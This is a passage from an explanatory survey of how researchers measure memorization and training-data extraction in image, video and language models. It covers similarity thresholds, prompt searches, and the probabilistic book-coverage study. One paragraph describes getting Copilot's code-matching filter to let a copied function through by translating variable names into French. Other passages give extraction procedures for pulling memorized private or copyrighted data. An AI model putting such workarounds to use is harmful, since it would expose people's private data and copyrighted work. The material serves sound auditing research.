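- *BLEU* is a score that researchers devised for machine translation. It takes the runs of one, two, three and four tokens in the output, finds the share of each that also occurs in the original, and combines the four shares into a geometric mean. Identical texts score 1. Outputs shorter than the original lose points.
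- The *longest common span* is the longest run of consecutive tokens that occurs in both texts.

Suppose a model reproduces a 50-token suffix but replaces three of the tokens. The edit distance is 3, so the normalized distance is 3/50 = 0.06. BLEU and the longest common span also depend on where the changes fall:

| Measure | Changes at tokens 13, 26 and 39 | Changes at tokens 48, 49 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
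| Exact match | Fails | Fails |
| Normalized edit distance | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| BLEU | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Longest common span | 12 tokens | 47 tokens |

Most readers would call either version a copy, but a rule that requires a 50-token span rejects both, and a rule that requires 40 tokens accepts only the second.

Rules that allow for edits can also classify the same output differently. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) counted a suffix as memorized if its BLEU score was above 0.75. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to five edits in 50 tokens. The example above passes both tests. If it had five substitutions spread evenly through the suffix, its BLEU score would drop to 0.73, so it would fail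 the first test but still pass the second.

Edit distance also depends on the unit. Ippolito and colleagues calculated it in characters, while Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used tokens. In a 50-token passage, replacing "the" with "a" changes 2% of the tokens but only about 1% of the characters. Some researchers instead use Hamming distance, which counts mismatched positions. It is quick to compute, but one extra token at the start shifts everything after it, so an otherwise perfect copy can mismatch at almost every position.

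### What the text measures miss and wrongly catch

All these measures compare wording, so they miss copies with changed wording. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues switched the filter on and asked Copilot for a famous function from the video game *Quake*. Copilot stopped partway. When they translated the variable names in the prompt into French, Copilot produced the rest of the function with French names, and the filter didn't block it. In other cases, Copilot's output passed the filter because its capitalization or spacing differed from the original.

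Normalizing the text removes differences in capitalization and spacing. A full translation or thorough paraphrase is harder to detect because it shares almost no runs of words with the original, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also match huge numbers of unrelated texts. A translated novel isn't a copy if memorization is defined as near-exact copying, but an auditor looking for leaked medical records would still want to know about a paraphrase.

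The measures also give every word the same weight. *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy* (2023) gives the example of a sentence containing someone's name, address and phone number. If the model gets only the street name wrong, the sentence fails the exact test but scores about 0.85 on BLEU. A wrong phone number would also leave most of the sentence intact, but it might matter much more to that person. For private data, it makes sense to check the sensitive details separately.

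Most false matches come from common or predictable text. One of Ippolito and colleagues' borderline examples, with a BLEU score of 0.76, is the opening of a copyright licence. The model did reproduce text from its training data, but so many web pages contain that licence that the match gives no information about any one of them. A model may also be able to continue lists and number sequences without having memorized them, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found with counting in Roman numerals. An auditor can report licences and other boilerplate separately, but needs controls to recognize predictable text.

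### Setting a threshold by hand

To find out which scores correspond to copies, people have to look at pairs. The researchers behind *MONET* sorted pairs of images into bands 0.05 wide by SSCD score and inspected a random sample from each. Above 0.75 they consistently found near-duplicates. Below it they found pictures that were merely related, such as different photographs of the same scene. An auditor can turn this into a fuller procedure:

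1. Sort the outputs into bands according to the score of their nearest training item.
2. Draw pairs at random from every band and shuffle them.
3. Have at least two people label each pair using the written definition, without seeing the score, and record how often they disagree.
4. For each possible threshold, estimate its *precision*, the share of pairs beyond it that are copies, and its *recall*, the share of all copies that lie beyond it.
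5. Choose a threshold and check it on pairs that nobody has labelled yet.

The fourth step must account for how many outputs each band contains. Suppose 100 outputs score above 0.75 and 90% of the labelled pairs there are copies, while 2,000 outputs score between 0.70 and 0.75 and only 10% are copies. A threshold of 0.75 flags 90 copies and 10 false matches. Lowering it to 0.70 adds 200 copies and 1,800 false matches. The higher threshold gives a trustworthy minimum count, but it misses most of the copies.

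Hand-labelling can also show what a threshold misses. Nasr and colleagues used a pixel threshold of 0.15 to identify 94 images from Stable Diffusion as copies. They then looked through the 1,000 outputs that their method ranked as most likely to be copies and found 13 near-copies that the threshold had rejected. Ippolito and colleagues chose their BLEU threshold by inspecting examples. Every example they inspected that scored above 0.75 was clearly memorized, and so were some that scored lower, but they cautioned that a human judge might not agree with every case the threshold catches.

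A threshold that works on one collection may fail on another. Embryo images all look much alike, so *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) used an SSCD threshold of 0.85 instead of the 0.6 used in earlier studies. The researchers chose this value by scoring altered versions of real embryo images and inspecting generated images at a range of scores. Somepalli and colleagues saw a similar effect in a model trained on everyday photographs. Its pictures of theatre curtains, peacocks and bananas had the highest similarity scores, but the team found no exact copies among them.

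Precision also falls when copies are rare. Pizzi and colleagues' recommended threshold of 0.75 has 90% precision on the DISC2021 test collection, where 10,000 of the 50,000 images being looked up are copies. If the threshold found 6,000 of those copies, it would also produce about 667 false matches, or 1.7% of the other 40,000 images. In an audit where only 50 of 50,000 outputs are copies, the same rates would give about 30 true matches and more than 800 false ones. The auditor therefore needs to label pairs from the audit itself.

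### Why counts from different studies don't compare

Thresholds vary so much that the numbers of copies found in different studies are hard to compare. Somepalli and colleagues looked for copying among Stable Diffusion images with an SSCD score above 0.5, while the embryo study required 0.85. An output that scores 0.7 would meet only the first threshold. The choice also matters for text. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages with greedy decoding, allowing five edits raised the share of copies from 0.61% to 1.62%.

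Some studies report a summary score instead of counting copies. *FPAN* (2025) reports a "replication score", the 95th percentile of the outputs' highest SSCD similarities. Suppose 40 of 1,000 outputs are exact copies and the rest all score 0.3. The 95th percentile is then 0.3, the same as for a model that copies nothing, because the copies make up less than 5% of the outputs. The maximum score is 1, but a single copy would also make it 1. *SolidMark* (2025) points out that counting the outputs above one threshold also hides how the scores are distributed. For example, a hundred outputs just above the threshold count the same as a hundred exact copies.

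Readers could recount the copies in two studies at the same threshold if both published the score of every output, along with labelled pairs from near their thresholds. The studies would also need to have used the same measure and searched comparable data.

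## Auditing an image generator

After choosing a measure and a threshold, an auditor has to choose which prompts to give the generator. Researchers have mostly used three kinds: random captions from the training data, captions of heavily duplicated images, and prompts already known to trigger copies.

The choice of captions can change the result enormously. Suppose three auditors test the same model, and 100 of its million training captions trigger copies. The first tries 9,000 random captions and should expect to hit about one of the 100, with a 41% chance of hitting none. The second tries the captions of the 1,000 most duplicated images, finds 50 copies and reports a rate of 5%. The third tries only the 100 captions already known to trigger copies and reports 100%.

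Random captions come closest to measuring the overall copying rate, but they don't show how often ordinary users get copies. Somepalli and colleagues point out that training captions contain key phrases tied to particular images, which may raise the rate, and that there is no standard sample of "typical" prompts to correct for this. Captions of duplicated images are better for finding as many copies as possible with limited resources. Known triggers work well for testing a filter or other fix, because they make the unprotected model produce many copies for the fix to prevent.

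### Random captions

Somepalli and colleagues began with training sets small enough to search completely. They trained diffusion models on 300 and 3,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and compared them with an existing model trained on all of CelebA. They generated 10,000 faces from each model. Faces resemble one another even without copying, so the researchers also measured how similar each training photograph was to its nearest neighbour in the training set. If a model's outputs are much more similar to the training photographs than this baseline, the model is probably copying.

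Most outputs of the 300-image model were nearly identical to a training photograph. The 3,000-image model also made blatant copies, but rarely. The scores of the model trained on the full collection overlapped the baseline, and even its highest-scoring outputs were only similar to training photographs. Models trained on 100, 1,083 and 8,189 flower pictures followed the same trend.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of training images. The researchers trained each of their own models for at least 300,000 steps, so a model with fewer images was also trained on each one more often. They note that repeating every image in a training set 1,000 times should produce the same model as including each image once, if the number of steps is the same.

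The larger model trained on everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection made no exact copies in 100,000 outputs. Stable Diffusion did copy, even though it was trained on far more data, so a large training set does not by itself prevent copying.

"Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?" took 9,000 random captions from a set of 12 million of Stable Diffusion's training images, generated a picture from each with version 1.4, and searched the 12 million images for the nearest match. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5. None of the outputs matched the training image whose caption was used as the prompt, so an auditor who compared each output only with that image would have reported no copying. Some copies depended on a phrase in the prompt. When a prompt included "Canvas Wall Art Print", about a fifth of the outputs contained one particular sofa from the training data,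 whatever artwork the prompt described.

Somepalli and colleagues consider 1.88% an underestimate for two reasons. Their detector probably missed some copies, and the 12 million images were less than 0.6% of the more than 2 billion on which the model trained. For example, the model reproduced Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which was in its training data but not in the part they searched. (Nasr and colleagues put the training set at only 160 million images. By that count the search covered 7.5%, which is still a small part.)

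The threshold, on the other hand, may make the figure too high. The researchers saw "a significant amount of copying" above 0.5, but they didn't confirm that all 170 pairs were copies. The 1.88% is therefore the share of outputs similar enough to inspect, and the true rate of copying could be higher or lower.

### Captions of the most duplicated images

In a sample of 1,000 outputs, the training images that Stable Diffusion matched most closely occurred about 34 times each in the searched data, compared with about 12 times for a random image. Nasr and colleagues took advantage of this link between duplication and copying. Their search had four steps:

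1. Use CLIP descriptors to find near-duplicates in the training data, and take the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images.
2. Generate 500 pictures from each caption, starting from different random noise each time. This made 175 million pictures.
3. Compare the 500 pictures for each caption with one another, and flag the caption if at least ten of them are nearly identical.
4. Rank the flagged groups by how alike their pictures are, and compare them with the training images.

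The third step works because different starting noise normally leads to different pictures. A caption that keeps producing the same picture has probably triggered a memorized one. Looking for groups of ten caused fewer false alarms than looking for pairs. It also spared the researchers from comparing all 175 million outputs with the whole training set.

This search found the 94 copies mentioned earlier, each of a different training image, and the researchers added 13 near-copies by eye. They give the total as 109, although 94 and 13 make 107. Of the images they extracted, 58% were photographs of a recognizable person, 17% showed products for sale and 14% were logos or posters.

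The same 94 images can support very different rates:

| What the rate counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct copied images per prompt | 94 / 350,000 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Distinct copied images per generated picture | 94 / 175 million | 1 in 1.9 million |
| Copies per generated picture, at ten per image | 940 / 175 million | 1 in 186,000 |
| Distinct copied images per training image | 94 / 160 million | 1 in 1.7 million |

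The first two rates differ by a factor of 500 because the researchers made 500 pictures per prompt. Making another 500 per prompt would have roughly halved the second rate unless it turned up many more copied images. The second rate also counts each copied image once, however often the model produced it. Each flagged group contained at least ten near-identical pictures, so the model must have produced at least 940 copies. If it had produced a copy all 500 times for each of 94 captions, there would have been 47,000 copies, or one in every 3,700 pictures.

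A developer could correctly quote a rate of one in 1.9 million, and a critic one in 3,700. For someone asking how many images the model can copy, the useful result is the 94 copies found, along with the prompts and number of attempts used to find them.

The count leaves out any image that appeared in fewer than ten of the 500 pictures. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, but the researchers had deliberately chosen heavily duplicated images, so the count provides little information about images with few duplicates.

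### Imagen and CIFAR-10

Nasr and colleagues also tested Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. They took the captions of its 1,000 most duplicated training images, again generated 500 pictures from each, and identified 23 training images as memorized. That is 2.3% of prompts, about 85 times the rate for Stable Diffusion.

They took this as clear evidence that Imagen memorized more, but the prompts weren't comparable. The Imagen test used only the top 1,000 images, while the Stable Diffusion test used the top 350,000. If 23 of Stable Diffusion's 94 copied images were among its top 1,000, the two models would have had the same rate within the top 1,000.

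Testing unusual images gives better evidence. The researchers ranked training images by how far their CLIP descriptors were from those of their 1,000 nearest neighbours. They extracted three of the 500 most unusual images from Imagen, all of which occurred only once in its training data. They tried 10,000 on Stable Diffusion and extracted none, whereas at Imagen's rate they would have extracted about 60.

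*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports an audit on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are small enough that every output could be compared with every training image. The researchers trained 16 models, each on a random half of the 50,000 photographs, and generated 65,536 pictures from each. Among these 1,048,576 pictures, they found copies of 1,280 distinct training images, which is 2.5% of the collection and about one for every 820 generated pictures.

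That total combines 16 models with different training data. When the researchers generated the same number of pictures from each of two published diffusion models trained on all of CIFAR-10, they found 232 and 301 copied images. Five generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, produced between 49 and 150 copies each. Models that made more realistic pictures tended to copy more.

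Removing 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retraining lowered the number of copied images from 1,280 to 986, so duplication explained only part of the copying. Some pictures also seem easier to memorize than others, because one of the adversarial networks had 244 copied images in common with the diffusion models, when about ten would be expected by chance.

### Copies with one part changed

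An online shop may photograph a room once and recolour the carpet for every colour it sells. A generator trained on these pictures can memorize the room and fill in any carpet. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, called such outputs *template verbatims*. The output copies almost the whole picture but may not match the training picture paired with its caption.

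Removing duplicates before training often leaves templates, which are images that match except for a part that varies, such as the carpet in a picture of a room. Because the images differ slightly, the filter may keep them all, and the model still trains on the same room many times. To detect a template, Webster searched the training collection for the image nearest to each output, masked the part that varied, and compared the rest pixel by pixel.

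Webster also found a way to choose prompts that needs much less computation. A memorized caption often produces a clear picture after a single denoising step, while other captions still give a blur. Webster measured how strongly that step changed the noise for the captions of the 2 million most duplicated images, and kept the top 30,000. A second test made four one-step pictures per caption and checked whether their edges fell in the same places. Webster estimated that the second test took 2,000 times less computation per caption than generating 500 complete pictures.

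Webster reported these counts for six models:

| Model | Near-duplicates removed before training? | Exact copies of the caption's own picture | Exact copies of another picture | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| OpenJourney | No | 73 | 14 | 29 |
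| Realistic Vision | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |

The two models known to have been trained on deduplicated data made almost no exact copies, but they still reproduced templates. (The paper's text says that Stable Diffusion 2 made no exact copies, although its table lists four.) OpenJourney and Realistic Vision, which other developers made by training Stable Diffusion 1 further, still copied many of the same images as the original. An auditor of such a model should therefore try the prompts that trigger copies in the original.

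The counts can't be used to rank the models, because Webster searched some more thoroughly than others. He tested DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney only on prompts that had looked promising on Stable Diffusion 1. For Midjourney, he entered about 100 of them by hand and varied the number of denoising steps until a copy appeared. The 15 copies prove that Midjourney v4 could reproduce training images, but they don't measure its overall rate of copying, and the search couldn't find images that only Midjourney had memorized.

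### Finding triggers without the training data

Both searches started from training captions from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. LAION was no longer available by 2024, so *MemBench* (Hong, Oh and Sung, 2024) introduced a way to find trigger prompts without it. The aim was to build a large set of triggers for testing methods that stop a model from copying.

They compared the noise a model predicts with a prompt to the noise it predicts without one. A trigger prompt pulls the output hard toward one picture from the first step, so the difference *D* is unusually large. Their search looks for prompts that make *D* large:

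1. Start with a sentence made entirely of blanks.
2. Pick a position at random and have BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, suggest words for it.
3. Calculate *D* for each suggestion and choose a word at random, favouring those with a high *D*.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, and keep the sentence with the highest *D*.
5. Generate 100 pictures from that sentence and look for groups of at least 20 similar ones.
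6. Search the web for a matching picture, and have a person check it.

In the third step, the probability of choosing the word *w* is

$$P(w)=\frac{e^{D(w)/K}}{\sum_v e^{D(v)/K}}$$

where the sum covers all the suggested words *v*. A small *K* makes the search pick the best word nearly every time, while a larger one lets it explore. The method took about two hours on one processor for each memorized image it found. Scoring 13 million prompts from real users and testing the best 200 took nearly six hours per image.

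Hong and colleagues then varied the wording of successful prompts, including Webster's. They ended up with 3,000 successful prompts for Stable Diffusion 1, but these produced only 151 different images, about 20 prompts for each. For Stable Diffusion 2, they had 1,500 prompts and 55 images. A fix that suppresses one image could succeed on 20 prompts at once, so auditors should average results by image before calculating a margin of error.

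With no fix, 45.1% of the pictures Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from these triggers had an SSCD similarity above 0.5. That is 24 times the share that Somepalli and colleagues found with random captions, using the same model, descriptor and threshold.

A match on the web or in any other public collection only suggests that the model trained on the picture. The inference is fairly safe, though, when many outputs generated from different starting noise converge on one distinctive photograph.

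### Newer image generators

The rates for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Imagen are now mainly of historical interest, but research on memorization still relies heavily on older models. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tests its method for reducing copying on 500 examples that Webster identified. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, it uses only templates because exact copies are much rarer. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) describes near-duplicates as hard to elicit from modern models and has only about 25 clear examples.

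*Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) had a similar problem with SDXL, a later and larger Stable Diffusion model, because few verified pairs of prompts and copied images were available. The researchers trained SDXL further on 51 of Webster's pairs to make it memorize them. They could then test a fix, but they couldn't measure how much SDXL had originally memorized.

Image autoregressive models, a newer kind of generator, divide a picture into tokens and predict them in sequence, much as a language model predicts text. An auditor can therefore supply the start of a training image and check whether the model completes it. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025), Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues did this with three models trained on ImageNet. They first measured how well each model predicted the tokens of every training image, and kept the five best-predicted images in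 each of 1,000 classes. They then gave the model the opening tokens of these 5,000 candidates and counted a completion as a copy if its SSCD similarity to the original was at least 0.75.

The researchers extracted 698 training images from the model VAR-d30, 36 from RAR-XXL and 5 from MAR-H. The same procedure produced no copies of images outside the training data, so the part of each image given to the model doesn't explain the matches. The 698 copies are 14% of the candidates and about 0.05% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The true share of training images may be higher, because they tested only the most promising candidates.

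Kowalczuk and colleagues contrast their 5,000 attempts with the 175 million pictures needed in an earlier study to find copies in Stable Diffusion, and conclude that autoregressive models leak more. The comparison is weak support for that conclusion because their prompts included part of the image, while the earlier prompts were only captions. Their better evidence is that the same membership inference test detected training images in the autoregressive models but did no better than guessing on the diffusion models.

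Auditors can also search without a prompt. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) added noise to a picture, had Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove it, and repeated this up to 10,000 times. Some pictures barely changed for thousands of rounds. In one run, the output settled on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 rounds, then moved to a room with a white couch. A reverse image search found both rooms on shopping websites, with different artworks pasted onto the walls. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* had already traced the same rooms to duplicated training images. This method can find copies whose captions an auditor would never think to try as prompts, but it doesn't measure how often users would see those copies.

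*MMDT* (2025), a broad comparison of image generators, ranks Stable Diffusion 2 highest for memorization, although Webster found far fewer copies in it than in version 1. Both results can be right because *MMDT* ranks models by how similar their outputs are to training images, so a model can score high by making many pictures that resemble its training data without copying any of it. *MMDT* also found that six open models tended to reproduce the watermark of the photo agency Getty Images, a copied detail that a similarity score for the whole picture could easily miss.

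### Video generators

A generated video can copy the appearance of a training clip, its movement, or both. *Frame by Familiar Frame* (2024), an early study, found that several video models combined foregrounds and backgrounds from their training data. In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024), Chen, Liu and colleagues measured how often such copying happens. They gave 500 captions of the most duplicated clips in WebVid-10M, a public video collection, to four models trained on it.

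They counted an output as copied if any of its frames had an SSCD similarity above 0.4 to any frame of a training video. To find copied movement, they compared the direction and speed of each part of the picture over three consecutive pairs of frames, ignoring still shots and simple camera pans. They also tested RaMViD, which takes no prompts and was trained on a smaller collection.

| Model | Outputs with a copied frame | Outputs with copied movement |
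|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 18.0% | 33.1% |
| LaVie | 20.2% | 25.3% |
| VideoCrafter1 | 3.8% | 19.3% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 3.9% | 22.7% |
| RaMViD | 45.0% | 23.8% |

The first four rows are rates for heavily duplicated captions, so random captions would probably give lower rates. Comparing every pair of frames also creates many chances for an accidental match, and 0.4 is a low threshold. But the frame measure agreed well with people's judgments of 1,000 ModelScope videos, though the movement measure agreed less well.

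The video model ModelScope was built on Stable Diffusion and copied still images too. When Chen and colleagues gave it prompts known to trigger copies in image generators, 15.4% of its videos contained a copied image. Searching only a video model's video data can therefore miss copies that come from the image model it was built on.

Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VMDT*, reached the more reassuring conclusion that the seven models they tested were not reproducing training data pixel by pixel. They gave 1,000 WebVid captions to the models, which included the commercial systems Luma, Pika and Amazon's Nova Reel. The average similarity to the training videos was between 0.22 and 0.25 for every model.

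A model with an average that low can still produce copies. Both studies tested VideoCrafter2. Chen and colleagues measured its average similarity at only 0.27, on a different scale, but counted 3.9% of its outputs as copied. Potter and colleagues also saw watermarks from copyrighted training videos in some of VideoCrafter2's output. They would have tested their conclusion more directly by counting the outputs above a checked threshold.

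### Models that outsiders can't fully audit

Outsiders cannot fully audit Midjourney, DALL-E 3, Sora, Kling, Luma, Pika, Runway's Gen-3 or Nova Reel, because the companies behind them haven't published the training data. *VidLeaks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief technology officer declined to confirm whether Sora was trained on YouTube videos.

Auditors can still find individual copies in these systems by searching public collections. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses ten images that Midjourney v6 appears to have memorized, all with captions in LAION. The researchers chose these images because they appeared to be memorized, so the set can't be used to estimate how often Midjourney copies. A search that finds no copies would also be hard to interpret, because a commercial service may block a prompt before the model can respond. DALL-E, for instance, refused to generate images of many of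 the celebrities in the Midjourney set.

Outsiders can't fully audit a published model if some of its training data is private. Anyone can download LaVie, but its developers trained it on 25 million private videos as well as WebVid, so the 20.2% in the table covers only copies from WebVid. Developers can search their own data. The Imagen study's team included Google researchers, who could compare the outputs with Imagen's training images. But they couldn't publish the matching images, so readers can't check the 23 copies themselves.

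## Auditing a language model

An auditor of an image generator has to guess which captions will bring out copies. Language models are easier to test, because the opening of a training document is a natural prompt for the rest of it. Most audits of language models therefore use discoverable extraction. The usual test has five steps:

1. Draw passages of 100 tokens at random from the training data.
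2. Give the model the first 50 tokens of each passage.
3. Let the model generate 50 more by greedy decoding.
4. Count the passage as extracted if all 50 tokens match the original.
5. Divide the number of extracted passages by the number tried.

Researchers normally run this test on a *base model*, which continues the text it receives. Chatbots are base models that developers have trained further, and they tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it. Safeguards in deployed chat systems reduce reproduction even more, but the underlying model may still have memorized training text.

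Carlini and colleagues estimated that checking the whole Pile against GPT-J, the largest model in the GPT-Neo family, would take one graphics processor (GPU) more than 30 years, so they drew a sample of 50,000 passages. If a model has memorized 1% of its data, a random sample of that size will usually give an estimate within 0.1 percentage points of the true rate.

A random sample contains very few heavily repeated passages, so the researchers built a second sample to study duplication. It had 1,000 passages that occurred 6 to 8 times in the training data, 1,000 that occurred 724 to 861 times, and similar groups in between.

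The fourth step compares each output only with the passage the prompt came from. An auditor with an index of the training data can also check whether the output occurs anywhere else in it. For passages repeated 100 times, Carlini and colleagues found that 15.8% of outputs matched the expected suffix, but 32.6% occurred somewhere in the data. Documents that share an opening can continue differently, and the model may have memorized a continuation the auditor didn't expect.

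Exact matching also misses passages that a model has partly memorized. Eichin and colleagues followed a Pythia model through its training and tested it on passages that the finished model could reproduce. Early in training, it could predict more than 80% of the tokens in those passages, long before it could reproduce most of the passages without an error. An auditor who used exact matching at that stage would have reported little memorization.

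### Size, duplication and context in the 2022 tests

In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the share of passages extracted rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, duplication count and prefix length. Each tenfold increase in one of these factors added about the same number of percentage points as the previous tenfold increase in that factor.

GPT-J correctly completed the last 50 tokens of random 1,000-token passages 7% of the time. The smallest GPT-Neo model did so 4% of the time, and GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI trained on different data, did so 2% of the time. The estimate that GPT-J memorized at least 1% of the Pile comes from comparisons like this one and counts only text that GPT-J could complete and GPT-2 XL could not.

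The researchers then repeated the tests on other models, and the results were less consistent. Google's T5 models learn to fill in missing words, so the team counted a passage as memorized if the model filled every gap correctly. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters did this for 3.5% of passages repeated 100 times, whereas a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 53.6%. Memorization didn't always increase with repetition. T5 memorized more of the passages repeated 138 to 158 times than of those repeated 159 to 196 times, because the first group was mostly blank space.

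Removing duplicates from the training data reduced memorization of less repeated passages. Among passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, a model trained on that data reproduced 3.6%, and one trained on a deduplicated copy reproduced 1.2%. Deduplication made no difference for passages that had occurred more than about 100 times. The researchers suspect that it had left some near-duplicates behind.

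Meta's OPT models differed most. The version with 66 billion parameters reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million. Meta had removed duplicates from OPT's training data, which only partly overlapped with the Pile. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether the deduplication or the different data explained the gap. Size predicts memorization well only within one family of models, so an auditor can't estimate a new model's rate from its parameter count.

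### Measuring the probability of a copy

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it can miss a memorized passage because of a single token. Suppose a model gives the first token of the original suffix a probability of 0.45 and another token 0.50, then gives each later token of the original 0.99. Greedy decoding would pick the other token and miss the passage, but sampling would produce the original more than a quarter of the time.

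Greedy decoding can also overstate how often users would see a memorized passage. If each of the 50 tokens is the most probable choice but has a probability of only 0.6, greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, while a chatbot that samples from those probabilities would produce it about once in 120 billion attempts.

Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced the yes-or-no result with a probability. Let $p_z$ be the probability that the model produces the exact suffix in one attempt. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is $(1-p_z)^n$, so the chance of seeing the suffix at least once is

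$$1-(1-p_z)^n$$

They call a passage *(n, p)-discoverably extractable* if this chance is at least *p*. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) rearranges the formula to give the number of attempts needed:

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

For example, if every token in a 50-token suffix has a probability of 0.9, then $p_z = 0.9^{50}$, or about 0.0052. After 135 attempts there is an even chance that the suffix has appeared. The table compares this with other probabilities:

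| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token suffix | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 1 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 9 | 38 |
| 0.90 | 0.52% | 135 | 580 |
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | about 49,000 | about 210,000 |

The auditor can skip these attempts and calculate the probability of the true suffix directly. Given the prefix and suffix together, the model computes the probability of every token in a single pass, and the auditor multiplies the probabilities of the suffix's 50 tokens. This technique, called *teacher forcing*, takes less time than generating one continuation. It requires the model's token probabilities, so it works best on models that anyone can download.

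The probability that a model generates the original suffix depends on the decoding rule. Most of these studies use *top-k sampling* with *k* = 40, where the model draws each token from the 40 most probable ones, with their probabilities rescaled to add to 1. If even one token of the original falls outside the top 40, the whole suffix has probability zero.

An auditor who measures probabilities must also decide how low is too low. As the *Da Vinci Code* figures showed, a model can have memorized a passage that it is very unlikely to generate. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore call a memorized passage *extractably* memorized only if someone could realistically get the model to generate it. For some books, a probability of about $10^{-21}$ is enough for a passage to count as memorized. Even at a thousand attempts per second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to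 have a 95% chance of generating such a passage.

### Two hundred books

Copyright cases usually concern particular works. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) adapted probabilistic extraction to measure memorization one book at a time. The paper is the full account of the 200-book study mentioned earlier, and it covers 14 models.

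The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train Llama and EleutherAI used to train Pythia. The researchers drew 100 books at random and picked the other 100 by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. For each book and model, they did the following:

1. Take the first 100 tokens of the book and split them into a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each.
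2. Calculate the probability of the suffix with top-40 sampling.
3. Move ten characters forward and repeat, to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby*, with 270,870 characters, gives about 27,000 of these overlapping windows.
4. Mark every character that lies in a suffix with a probability of at least 0.1%.
5. Divide the number of marked characters by the length of the book. The result is the book's *coverage*.

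The windows overlap because the researchers usually didn't know where the developer had split the training text, and shifting a window slightly can change how easily the model reproduces a passage. A character counts as covered if any suffix containing it passes, so coverage is normally higher than the share of windows that pass.

The threshold of 0.1% is strict, because the tokens of a suffix need an average probability of about 87% to reach it. To check for false positives, the researchers also tested the method on models that had not been trained on the full books. Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, reproduced only widely quoted passages in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, such as verses from the King James Bible. The Llama models reproduced only copyright notices and popular quotations from four books published after Meta had trained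 Llama 3.1.

The table gives some results from the main experiments, showing coverage at thresholds above 0.1% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
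| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 96% of *Harry Potter* and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Most of the 200 books, like *Sandman Slim*, had coverage below 2%. The researchers deliberately included popular titles, so we can't infer the proportion of heavily memorized books in Books3 from this sample.

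Models of similar size sometimes memorized very different amounts of the same book. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly drawn titles, was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek's 67B model. Nobody outside Alibaba and DeepSeek knows whether those companies used Books3, so differences in training data may explain some of the gap. But Meta trained every Llama model on Books3, and newer versions still tended to memorize more of a book than older ones of the same size, so Meta's other training choices must matter too.

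A model may have memorized more of a text than a low coverage figure suggests. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. For other books, longer prefixes made little difference. An auditor who tests one novel should therefore try several prefix lengths before reporting a low figure.

High coverage doesn't mean that someone could extract the book as one continuous text. Each window starts from 50 tokens of the true text, so a person copying a book this way would already need at least half of it. To test Llama 3.1 70B without those prompts, Cooper and colleagues gave it the first few words of *Harry Potter* and then fed its own output back to it. This produced the near-complete copy described at the start. They call that result an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

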